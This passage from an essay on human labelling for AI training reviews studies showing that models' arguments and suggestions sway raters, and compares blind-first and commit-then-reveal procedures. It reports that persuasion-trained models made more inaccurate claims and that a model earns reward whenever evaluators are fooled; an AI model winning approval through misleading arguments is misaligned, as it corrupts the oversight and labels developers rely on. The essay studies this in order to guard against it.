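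A label given after reading the model's argument reflects both what the rater would have thought anyway and what the argument changed. RLHF rewards the two together. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions before and after the conversation, so they could train a reward model on the change alone. Such a model gives a true claim and a false one the same score if they change people's opinions by the same amount.

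Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. They found that where their training and prompting methods made the models more persuasive, those methods also systematically made the models less accurate.

Much of the extra persuasion seems to have come from including more facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. In a conversation of average length, that is about one claim every 20 seconds, too fast for someone to look them all up. The reward model also favoured replies with more claims when choosing replies for the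 open models.

This doesn't prove that false claims persuaded people better than true ones would have, because a model that has to produce 25 claims may run out of accurate ones. The reason for the errors hardly matters for training, since a reward based on opinion change doesn't penalise them.

The political study is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how much ordinary training would reduce accuracy. Its models were in effect rewarded for persuasion. Each had to argue for its assigned position and couldn't gain by switching to a better-supported one, and participants received a fixed fee whatever they ended up believing. Many political questions also have no gold label. In ordinary RLHF on factual questions, raters judge whether an answer is right, so a model can often win their approval by answering correctly.

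But a bonus for accurate evaluators doesn't reward the model for being right. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators twice as much for a correct judgement of an answer about a story as for a wrong one. A model trained on those judgements would still have earned its reward whenever an evaluator believed it, even if the evaluator was wrong and lost the bonus. The bonus gives evaluators a reason to look for errors, but it protects the training only to the extent that they find them.

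### Testing a model on labels it helped to make

If Wen and colleagues had tested only for approval, they would have concluded that all three training runs, two on stories and one on programs, had worked. A test can also go wrong more directly, when the model helps produce the answers it is later scored against.

Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara compared labels given with and without a model's suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 350 crowd workers (410 in a fuller manuscript) and 7,000 annotations. The workers read short quotations from community discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and chose from 20 tags, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each of 200 quotations, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw tags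 suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, either as a list or already highlighted on the screen.

GPT-4 suggested tags without giving reasons, so these labels still count as blind, but the suggestions influenced them. Workers without help chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. Workers who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

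Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against each set of labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones.

| Model tested | Scored against unaided labels | Scored against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The tags being tested were identical in both columns, so the scores differed only because the labels had changed, not because the models had improved.

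This kind of tagging is subjective, and there was no gold label to show which set of labels was better. Unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and a suggestion may sometimes have helped a worker notice a tag that fit, so some of the higher score could be deserved. A developer can't tell how much from the score alone, because it would also rise if people accepted whatever the model proposed.

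The usual quality checks would not have exposed the problem. Workers with suggestions did no worse on comprehension questions about the task, took no less time per quotation, and felt more confident in their answers. They also agreed with each other more, which researchers normally treat as a sign of reliable labels, but they agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, the share of its suggestions that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

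GPT-4's suggestions also affected what the labels seemed to show about the community. Unaided workers applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotations, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions listed on the screen, workers applied it to 19, a difference that might lead a health department to plan a rather different campaign.

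Labels made with one model's help may also raise other models' scores. GPT-4's tags matched Llama's with an F1 score of 0.62, noticeably higher than either model's score against the unaided workers' tags. Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably have raised Llama's score too, although Schroeder and colleagues don't report that comparison. If so, a developer can't make a test fair just by using a competitor's model for the suggestions.

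## Labelling before the argument is seen

Blind-first labelling is the surest way to keep a model's argument from affecting a label. The rater labels the claim before reading the argument, and that label is then used unchanged. Hiding the argument on the rater's screen is not enough, because it can also affect the label through the wording of the claim or through whoever corrects the label later.

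### The procedure

For a question like the one about the Belphins, there are four steps:

1. The developer separates the claim from the case for it. A program, or a person who won't label the item, turns the model's output into a plain question with possible answers and removes the reasons, quotations and expressions of confidence.
2. The rater receives the material that would settle the question, here the whole story, and enough time to use it.
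3. The rater chooses an answer and states how sure she is. The software stores both and allows no changes.
4. The developer trains or tests on that label, and makes sure that nobody who knows the model's case has altered it along the way.

Where possible, the question should leave out the model's verdict too. A label still counts as blind if the rater knows only the verdict, but GPT-4's suggested tags changed what workers chose even though they came without reasons. Asking "robots or aliens?" works as well as asking whether "aliens" is right, and a program can compare the rater's choice with the model's afterwards. If there are no fixed options, the rater can write a short answer. Whoever decides whether it matches the model's answer shouldn't see the argument either.

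Blind-first labelling limits labellers to source material and excludes quotations picked by the model, because picking them is part of arguing. This is a drawback, since search results with such quotations helped the newcomers in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

Later corrections can let the model influence the labels again. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions, and a blind rater is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is. A supervisor rechecks the 38 labels that disagree with the model and makes no mistakes. She corrects 24 of them, so 94 of the 100 labels are now right. The other six are still wrong because the rater and the model made the same mistake, so she didn't recheck them. If the developer scores the model against these labels, it appears to be right on 86 questions instead of 80. The supervisor never read an argument, but she used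 the model's verdicts to choose which labels to check. Rechecking a random sample would avoid this.

### Why raters can't just ignore the argument

Research on hindsight suggests that people are bad at judging as if they hadn't read something. Showing everyone the argument and asking them to ignore it when labelling would therefore probably be less reliable, though simpler. In Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then divided 100% among four possible outcomes. For some students, the passage ended with a sentence reporting that one of the four had happened, and for most of them the report was false. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average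 of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which details students thought mattered. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 if they had read that the British won, and at 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. A rater who has read the model's argument may weigh the details of a story in the same lopsided way, so rereading the story won't necessarily restore the view she would have had without the argument.

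Fischhoff then gave 80 students a reported outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. That outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than the earlier 10.8. He asked another 94 students to answer as they thought other students had, and those who knew a reported outcome gave it 8.7 points more than those who didn't.

These figures should be read with some caution. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, two of which failed. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12.

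Economists found a related failure in an experiment where people had money at stake. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), 51 business students read financial reports on eight companies and predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of it. Camerer and colleagues describe such a guess as a mixture:

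guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the first group's average prediction

Someone who completely ignores the extra knowledge has a w of 0, and someone who assumes everybody shared it has a w of 1. One company, Diamond Shamrock, had earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced this by about 30 cents. It went on to earn $3.66. Once you know that, the 30 cents look like an obvious clue, and you may well assume the first group noticed it too.

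The informed students' guesses of the first group's predictions were too close to the actual earnings. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who didn't. Another 31 students, who had not seen the actual earnings, guessed without bias.

Camerer and colleagues found that the bias in students' guesses was about half as large when groups of nine traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, although the reduction was significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased students traded somewhat more often, which may have helped the others correct themselves. Raters who label items separately can't correct each other this way.

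If approval rates mixed in the same way, an instruction to ignore the argument would achieve only part of what blinding does. In the earlier table, a blind rater approved 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a rater who read an argument she couldn't check approved 90% and 70%. With a w of 0.5, the second rater would approve 80% and 50% if told to ignore the argument. Her approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.33 for the blind rater.

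Judges rely on this kind of instruction when they tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence, and *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeals courts repeatedly accept it as a sufficient safeguard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction did not effectively remove the effect.

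Jurors may be partly unwilling to ignore the evidence, since someone who believes a confession may not want to acquit on a technicality. The business students had no such motive, because their bias only cost them money, which suggests that they were unable to ignore what they knew. A rater could be unable to ignore the model's argument, or she could be unwilling to, because an argument that convinces her looks like a good reason to approve.

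Raters might find a model's argument easier to set aside than the facts in these experiments, because they know the argument may be wrong. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, fact-checkers read several warnings that the assistant could be misleading, and its mistakes still misled them.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have faced the same problem. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged, with a clear print from a suspect. If she studies the suspect's print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge, and so use the suspect's print to interpret the evidence against him. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official inquiry pointed to this kind of circular reasoning, and that was partly why the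 FBI moved towards a fixed order of examination.

In a 2015 letter to a forensic journal, *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues divide potentially biasing information into five levels. Most of them have a fairly close counterpart in labelling, though the right-hand column is only an analogy:

| Source of bias in forensic work | Counterpart in labelling |
|---|---|
| The crime-scene evidence itself | The wording of the claim |
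| Reference samples from a suspect | The model's verdict and argument |
| Other information about the case | Other raters' labels, or news about the model |
| Expectations from experience | Knowing what the model usually gets right |
| The organisation and its culture | Pressure to work fast or agree with colleagues |

The examiner should never see information irrelevant to her task, such as a suspect's confession. A case manager can read the file and pass on only what the examiner needs. She does need the suspect's print, so the laboratory can only delay showing it to her. Under the procedure that Dror and colleagues call linear sequential unmasking, she examines the mark from the scene and writes down her analysis, and how confident she is in each part of it, before she sees the suspect's print.

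An older version let examiners change the first analysis later in any way, as long as they recorded the changes. Dror and colleagues object that a record makes biased changes visible but doesn't prevent them. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add features to the first analysis but not delete any. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative judgements freely, but either forbid changes to confident ones or require a second examiner who hasn't seen the suspect's print. Blind-first labelling is stricter than all these, since the first label is final.

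*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the idea to expert decisions in general, including those with no suspect's sample to compare. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the resulting rules. Experts should see only relevant information. They should start with the actual evidence, then see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant of the remaining items first. For example, a pathologist would examine the body before reading about the case. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a version that laboratories can use in casework. By the same criteria, a rater would read the story first, then any quotations the model had selected from it, and the model's reasoning last.

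There is good evidence for the bias that these procedures are meant to prevent. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a photograph of an unknown offender with three possible matches. Some also saw scores showing how similar a machine supposedly found the faces. The scores were random, but people judged a face as more similar to the offender's if its score was higher. None of the three was the offender, yet 74% of the people who saw scores picked one. (That figure includes mistakes people would have made without any scores.)

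There is less evidence in this work that the order of examination makes experts more accurate. Dror and colleagues propose their procedure without reporting a trial of it. They cite an FBI study in which an examiner made a false identification after substantially revising the analysis of the mark, but we can't tell from one case how often the procedure would prevent such errors. The fact-checking study is more direct evidence for labelling. When the assistant was wrong about a sentence, unaided raters did better than raters who saw its full case.

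Some forensic scientists object that withholding background information makes examiners less accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's reply, which uses a mathematical model. In the model, irrelevant information can lead examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Even accurate background information can be counted twice, as when a confession sways the examiner and the jury then hears about both the confession and the match.

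### Hard cases for the word "blind"

A claim can contain its own argument. "The Belphins, who came from another solar system, are aliens" gives a reason along with the answer. The developer can shorten it to "the Belphins are aliens", but that won't work for every item. In fact-checking, the rater has to judge the sentence as the model wrote it, and an exact date or a percentage with a decimal point can make a false sentence sound well researched. Dror and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with handwriting, where the examiner has to study the letters but can hardly avoid reading the words. Developers could measure the effect by showing a false claim to some raters in plain wording and to others in polished wording, then comparing how often each group approves it.

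Raters who use chatbots every day may also be able to guess which option the model would choose and how it would defend it. If a rater follows her guess, and guesses well, the developer learns almost nothing from her agreement, even though she has never seen the model's argument. Hiding the model's verdict doesn't prevent this. Explaining to raters why the developer wants their own answer may help, but some will still guess the model's answer, especially on questions they find hard.

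Some raters will ask a chatbot, as Xu and colleagues allowed their unaided raters to do. That was reasonable for a comparison with how people ordinarily work, but a developer can't treat labels from such raters as blind without knowing what they read.

A subtler problem is that a rater can give a blind label on one story after reading the model's arguments on 50 others. By then she may have picked up the model's habits, such as taking the opening pages of a story at face value. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) is based on an experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated values for a set of objects. Some then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects improved, but they also misremembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. What people learn from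 some items evidently affects their judgments about others. The people in that experiment learned facts, but a model's arguments can also teach a rater to make the model's mistakes.

A developer can avoid this by keeping separate groups of raters, so that those who give blind labels never read the model's arguments. If there are too few raters for that, each can finish all the blind labels before reading the first argument. Using only newcomers would be a mistake, since the fact-checkers' unaided accuracy was higher in the later experiments. Raters can practise on items that come with gold labels instead of the model's explanations.

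When the item is itself an essay or a proof, the rater can judge only the underlying question before reading the model's argument. For example, if the claim is that n² + n is even for every whole number n, she can try 1, 2, 3 and 4, get 2, 6, 12 and 20, and record that the claim is probably true. But suppose the model argues that every square is even and that adding n doesn't change this. The claim is true, but the proof is invalid because 3² is 9, and she can discover this only by reading the proof.

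A labeller's blind view of a claim is more useful when she is sure the claim is false. If she knows that 2 doesn't equal 1, she knows that any proof of 2 = 1 contains a mistake, however convincing the algebra looks. A blind rejection of the conclusion therefore also counts against the proof, but a blind approval is very little evidence that the proof works.

Even the conclusion of an essay may not be right or wrong. Before reading an essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a rater can record her own view and list the considerations a fair essay should cover, such as deliveries and disabled residents. She can then check the essay against this list, which the model had no part in writing. Her score for the essay is still an exposed label, because she is judging the argument she has just read.

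### The price of an independent label

Blind labels are only as accurate as the raters are on their own. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people's first answers were right only 55% of the time, so their agreement with the model had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. That is slightly worse than the ratio of 1.29 for the invented rater who has read a strong argument she can't check.

Such labels are mostly noise. A developer can reduce the noise by collecting more labels, but this quickly becomes expensive. If raters are right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time. If they are right only 55% of the time, reaching 90% takes about 160 raters. Real raters share many of their mistakes, so even 160 may not be enough.

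Training suffers too. With the reweighting in the earlier worked example, five rounds of blind labels from raters who were right 70% of the time raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 99%. With raters who were right 55% of the time, the share would rise only to 73%. Exposed labels raised it to 82% in that example, starting from equal numbers of plain and strong arguments, but those raters were better judges to begin with. Blind labels from the 55% raters would at least not reward strong arguments.

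Before choosing blind-first labelling, a developer should have raters label some items with known answers, without help. If they do little better than chance, they need help or the developer needs other raters. The results should also show whether raters tend to make the same mistakes. If a misleading passage leads most of them to the same wrong answer, training on their blind labels will teach the model that answer, and collecting more labels will only make the majority label more likely to be wrong.

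## Does recording a first judgement protect the second?

Blind-first labelling gives up whatever a rater could have learned from the model's argument. Commit-then-reveal keeps the blind label and then lets the rater read the argument and reconsider:

1. The rater receives the question and the source material, but no argument from the model. She records an answer and how sure she is of it.
2. The software locks that answer.
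3. It then shows her the model's argument, usually along with the verdict.
4. She keeps her answer or changes it, and the software stores this revised label next to the first.

Suppose a rater reads the story about the Belphins, answers "robots" and says she is 70% sure. She then reads the model's case for "aliens" and switches to that answer. The developer still has her blind label and can see that she changed it after reading the argument. If she had read the argument first, the developer would have only her answer of "aliens" and wouldn't know what she would have answered without the argument.

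The procedure therefore protects the first label, but it is much less clear whether it protects the second, because the labeller still gives that one after reading the model's argument. The hope is that someone who has already formed a view will weigh the argument against it, and be harder to mislead than someone who hasn't.

To test whether recording a first answer protects the final one, researchers need two groups who read the same arguments about the same items, with only one group recording an answer first. They also need to compare the final labels separately for items where the model is right and items where it is wrong, since a rater who ignored every argument would look perfectly protected on the wrong ones. Counting how many raters change their answers isn't enough. If one in ten raters who recorded a first answer switches to a wrong one, the argument may still have had an effect,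 but without that first answer it might have misled three in ten, or the same one in ten. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, for instance, participants recorded a guess and still moved to the model's answer, but no comparison group skipped the guess.

### Guessing dates with an adviser

One of the clearest tests predates today's language models. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked Canadian students to estimate the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. For each event, the students also saw the estimate of an "adviser", who was another student. Some gave their own estimate before seeing the adviser's, and others gave it afterwards.

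All the students then stated the probability that the true year fell within an interval around the adviser's estimate, such as 1910 to 1930 if the adviser had said 1920. This probability measures their confidence in the adviser.

| Experiment and estimate | Distance from adviser, committed first | Distance from adviser, saw adviser first | Confidence in adviser, committed first | Confidence in adviser, saw adviser first |
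|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 years | 84 years | 48.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 158 years | 60 years | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| 3, own estimate | 172 years | 96 years | | |
| 3, final estimate | 108 years | 73 years | 48.8% | 54.4% |

In the first two experiments, students who committed first gave no second estimate, so those distances only compare unaided guesses with aided ones. The third experiment, with 88 students, tested the revised answer. Both groups gave an "own" estimate and then a final one, for which they could use the adviser's figure. Students who had seen that figure from the start were told to give the guess they would have made without it. Like the people in the hindsight experiments, they couldn't do this, and their "own" estimates were far closer to the adviser's than truly unaided ones were.

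Students who had committed first gave final estimates that were on average 108 years from the adviser's, compared with 73 for the others. A few events from the distant past inflate these averages, but the medians, 21 and 12 years, show the same pattern. Committing first reduced the adviser's influence on the second answer, but that influence was still substantial.

The difference in confidence is harder to justify. By the time students judged the adviser, both groups had the same information: the adviser's figure and whatever history they remembered. The order should therefore have made no difference, yet in all three experiments the students who had seen the figure first trusted it more. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. The adviser's figure pulls a student's own guess towards it without her fully noticing. She then takes their closeness as a sign that the adviser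 is right, even though her guess is not independent of the figure.

The third experiment supports this explanation. Once Koehler and Beauregard took into account how close each student's "own" estimate was to the adviser's, the difference in confidence between the groups disappeared. In the second experiment, they first asked some students how much the adviser had influenced them, and then how confident they were. The most common answer to the first question was 10 out of 10, but being asked it made no detectable difference to the students' confidence. Knowing that the advice had influenced them evidently didn't help them correct for it.

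Participants who recorded a judgement first still did not assess the adviser well. In the third experiment, the adviser's intervals contained the true year for only 15 of the 100 events, but even the more sceptical group put the probability that an interval was correct at nearly 49%.

The experiment also doesn't show whether committing to a first estimate made the final answers more accurate, because it measured their distance from the adviser's estimate, not from the true year. Koehler and Beauregard point out that people tend to give others' opinions too little weight, so the extra influence of seeing the adviser's estimate first might even improve their answers.

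### Weight on advice

Researchers who study advice usually measure how far a person moves towards it as a fraction of the distance she could have moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that the Hudson's Bay Company was formed in 1750. An adviser says 1650, and she settles on 1720. She has moved 30 of the 100 years between her guess and the adviser's, so her weight on advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and 1 means she adopted the adviser's figure.

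That 0.3 is typical. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Soll and Larrick (2009), who found that people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving about halfway is generally better if the adviser is as reliable as you are and their mistakes are unrelated to yours. The company in the example was formed in 1670, so the person ends up 50 years out. She would have been only 30 years out if she had split the difference.

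People may discount advice from algorithms less than advice from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight on advice of about 0.45 in a study of algorithmic advice by Logg and colleagues (2019), and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system.

The measure only works if the first estimate is independent. In Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment, students who committed to an estimate before seeing the adviser's figure gave the adviser an average weight of 0.38, and those who had seen the figure from the start gave it 0.32, a difference that was not significant. The 0.32 understates the adviser's influence, because the figure had already pulled those students' "own" estimates closer to it and the formula doesn't count that earlier movement.

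A fairer comparison uses the distance of the unaided guesses, 172 years, as the starting point for both groups. Measured this way, committed students closed about 37% of the gap and the others about 58%. With medians, which give less weight to the distant past, the figures are 62% and 78%.

Raters can't move partway between labels such as "correct" or "robots", so if they discount the arguments, they change their minds less often. Whether this is good depends on the arguments. Take the invented rater from earlier, who approves 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones when blind, and suppose that committing first halves the arguments' effect on her. If she can't check the arguments, the likelihood ratio for her approval rises from 1.29 to 1.6. An instruction to ignore the arguments would give the same improvement if it halved their effect.

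Suppose the rater can check the arguments and, without committing first, would approve 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If committing first halves the arguments' effect, those rates become 82.5% and 25%, and the ratio between them drops from 4.75 to 3.3. If committing only makes raters harder to persuade, it keeps their revised labels closer to their blind ones, which helps when the arguments mislead them and hurts when the arguments inform them. To do better, the procedure would have to make raters resist bad arguments more than good ones.

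### Advice from AI systems

Several experiments have compared judging before seeing AI advice with seeing the advice first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews some of the earlier ones, all with lay participants. It reports that in Green and Chen (2019), people who recorded a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation predicted marginally better overall. It also reports that in Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people who decided first relied less on wrong AI advice. Neither result shows whether deciding first also made people follow correct advice less often. A third study, by Fogliato and other colleagues (2021), detected no effect of the order.

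The 2022 study tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. An AI system gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those it classified as present, but gave no arguments. Eleven radiologists saw its output from the start. The other eight made a full set of diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them.

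The radiologists who committed first agreed less with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. These figures cover the findings on which experts were expected to disagree least, so the gold labels are most reliable there:

| | AI shown from the start | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio for agreement | 2.5 | 2.8 |

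We calculated the ratios ourselves. Each finding is either present or absent, so a radiologist who was wrong where the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Agreement from a radiologist who recorded a judgement first was slightly more informative, but with so few participants the difference could easily be chance. Across all findings, radiologists who recorded a judgement first were right on 90%, the others on 91%, and the AI alone on 94%. Following the AI more closely therefore usually helped, despite the extra mistakes when it was wrong.

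These high percentages partly reflect how rare the findings were. Only 7% were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have been right 93% of the time. The effect of order is easier to see among findings that the AI flagged. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of these findings as present, and those who recorded their own judgement first marked 65%. Nearly all of that gap came from less serious findings. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully at those anyway.

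The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses afterwards, and kept their answer in about 95% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. This weakens the case for calling the second diagnosis protected, because it is hard to distinguish radiologists who weighed the AI's output carefully from those who barely looked at it.

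Experts changed their answers much more in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight specialists, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with help from an AI system, which showed its own percentage, the cells it had detected and some example images to explain its reasoning. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 when the experts faced a ten-second countdown and 0.41 when they didn't.

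The AI's help reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above or below 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right answers wrong.

Recording a correct answer didn't stop these experts from giving a wrong one later. But the study can't show whether recording it gave them any protection, because there was no comparison group that saw the AI's figure from the start. After two weeks, the experts may barely have remembered their first estimates, so they probably weren't defending them. Some of the 67 changes might have happened without the AI, since the same person rarely gives exactly the same estimate twice.

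*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) looked at what people read before they see AI text. The researchers showed 278 Americans real descriptions of four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product from its description, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and rated it again. They then read whichever they hadn't seen and rated the product a third time. The summaries and reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other.

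An AI summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

This experiment tests which evidence should come first. It doesn't compare people who recorded a first judgement with people who didn't, because all the participants rated the product before they saw any AI text. It offers some support for letting raters read the story before the model's argument about it, and suggests that having read the source matters more than having typed an answer. But the ratings were opinions with no correct answer, so Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a participant who resisted the AI summary was right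 to do so.

### Two labelling projects

Two projects published in 2026 used versions of commit-then-reveal to produce labels. In *ReasonScaffold*, Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had people label 500 remarks from conversations. One task was to decide whether a remark was positive, negative or neutral, and the other was to decide whether it expressed an opinion. After labelling everything unaided, the annotators went through the remarks again with a language model's reasoning about each one. They didn't see the model's label, and were told to revise their own only if the reasoning pointed out something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

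| Task | Labels revised | Agreement before (kappa) | Agreement after (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative or neutral | 0.74% | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Opinion or not | 1.05% | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance. It is 0 if they agree no more often than that, and 1 if they always agree.

Kappa rose from 0.76 to almost 1 even though the annotators changed fewer than one label in a hundred. Each revision can settle at most one disagreement between a given pair of annotators, so if each annotator changed 0.74% of labels, the pair could settle disagreements on at most about 1.5% of the remarks. That is enough to produce such a rise only if around 96% or more of the labels were the same, say "neutral". Two annotators would then agree on about 93% of remarks by chance. Because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, it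 would rise this much if raw agreement went from roughly 98.4% to 99.9%. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava don't give the distribution of labels, so this is an inference from their figures. If it's right, the annotators had very little to disagree about even before the revisions.

Higher agreement also doesn't mean higher accuracy. Suppose a speaker says "Great, another meeting." One annotator hears sarcasm and labels it negative, and another labels it positive. After reading the model's argument that "great" is a word of praise, the first annotator switches to positive. The two annotators now agree on the wrong label. If the argument had instead been that the remark was sarcastic, and the second annotator had switched to negative, kappa would have risen by the same amount.

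Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge this and had no gold labels to check against. They do argue that the revisions show little sign of undue influence, because there were few of them and they went both from positive to negative and from negative to positive. The second point is weak, because a model that labels some remarks positive and others negative would pull labels in both directions even if annotators always deferred to it. The relevant figure is the number of revisions that moved towards the model's answer.

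Withholding the model's label may not have hidden much either. If an explanation lists three signs of annoyance in a remark, most readers can guess that the model labelled it negative. The study also had no group that read the reasoning from the start, so it can't show whether making a first judgement without the reasoning made people more careful with it later.

In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), the language-learning company Duolingo labelled short texts in 11 languages by what they implied about the speaker, so that an app could match sentences to its characters. "My wife is smart", for example, counts as evidence that the speaker is an adult. Annotators made their first judgements without seeing the model's outputs. A senior expert then checked a random sample of labels and some of those that disagreed with a model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear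 evidence against it.

This rule builds discounting into the procedure, so it doesn't depend on how stubborn a particular rater is. The burden of proof is on the change, whoever proposes it. The person who revises a label also isn't the one who gave it, so attachment to one's own answer matters less.

Gao and colleagues don't report how many labels changed after annotators saw the model's outputs, or how agreement changed. Each language had only one main annotator, so there was usually no second annotator to compare with. The paper's kappas, which range from 0.12 for "child" to 0.80 for "elderly", compare the company's old labels with new ones made under revised guidelines. They show how much the labels changed overall, including changes due to the new definitions, but don't measure the effect of seeing the model's outputs.

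The project does illustrate why a developer might want a second look. Measured against the final labels, the old ones were rarely wrong when they said that an attribute was present, but for most attributes they missed many of the cases, often about half. A model had noticed some of these, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" People who label thousands of texts overlook things, and a pointer to a phrase they missed is the kind of argument they can check at once. (Some of the missed cases probably reflect the new guidelines, not carelessness.)

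None of these four 2026 studies combines an argument from a model, gold labels and a comparison group that skipped the first judgement. The pathology study had gold labels and some explanation, but no such group. So the best evidence that committing first protects the second judgement still comes from older experiments where the adviser gave an answer without an argument. A rater who knows her own reasons but not the adviser's has an obvious reason to discount the advice, and a well-argued case removes it. Recording a first judgement could therefore protect less against arguments than it did against a date or a flag on an X-ray.

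### Attachment and carelessness

Recording a first judgement might make raters too attached to it. Someone who has recorded "robots" as their answer may defend it against a sound argument to avoid admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, who found that people regretted decisions more after reversing them, even when the reversal had improved the outcome.

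The radiologists made only 70 revisions, but the study did not measure why they revised so rarely. They may have been attached to their first judgements, had good reason to trust their own reading over the AI's, or found it tedious to reopen a list of 33 findings they had just completed. Those who recorded their own judgement first called the AI's help useful on only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to say that it sped up their work, although both groups spent just over three minutes per image on average.

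Koehler and Beauregard's third experiment found no sign that committing to an answer before seeing advice made students cling to it. Students who committed first put slightly less weight on their own estimates than the others did, 0.62 compared with 0.68. This isn't a clean test, though, because the other students had also entered an "own" estimate and may have felt just as attached to it. A better experiment would have some raters record an answer and others only think of one, then show both groups the same arguments, half of them sound and half faulty.

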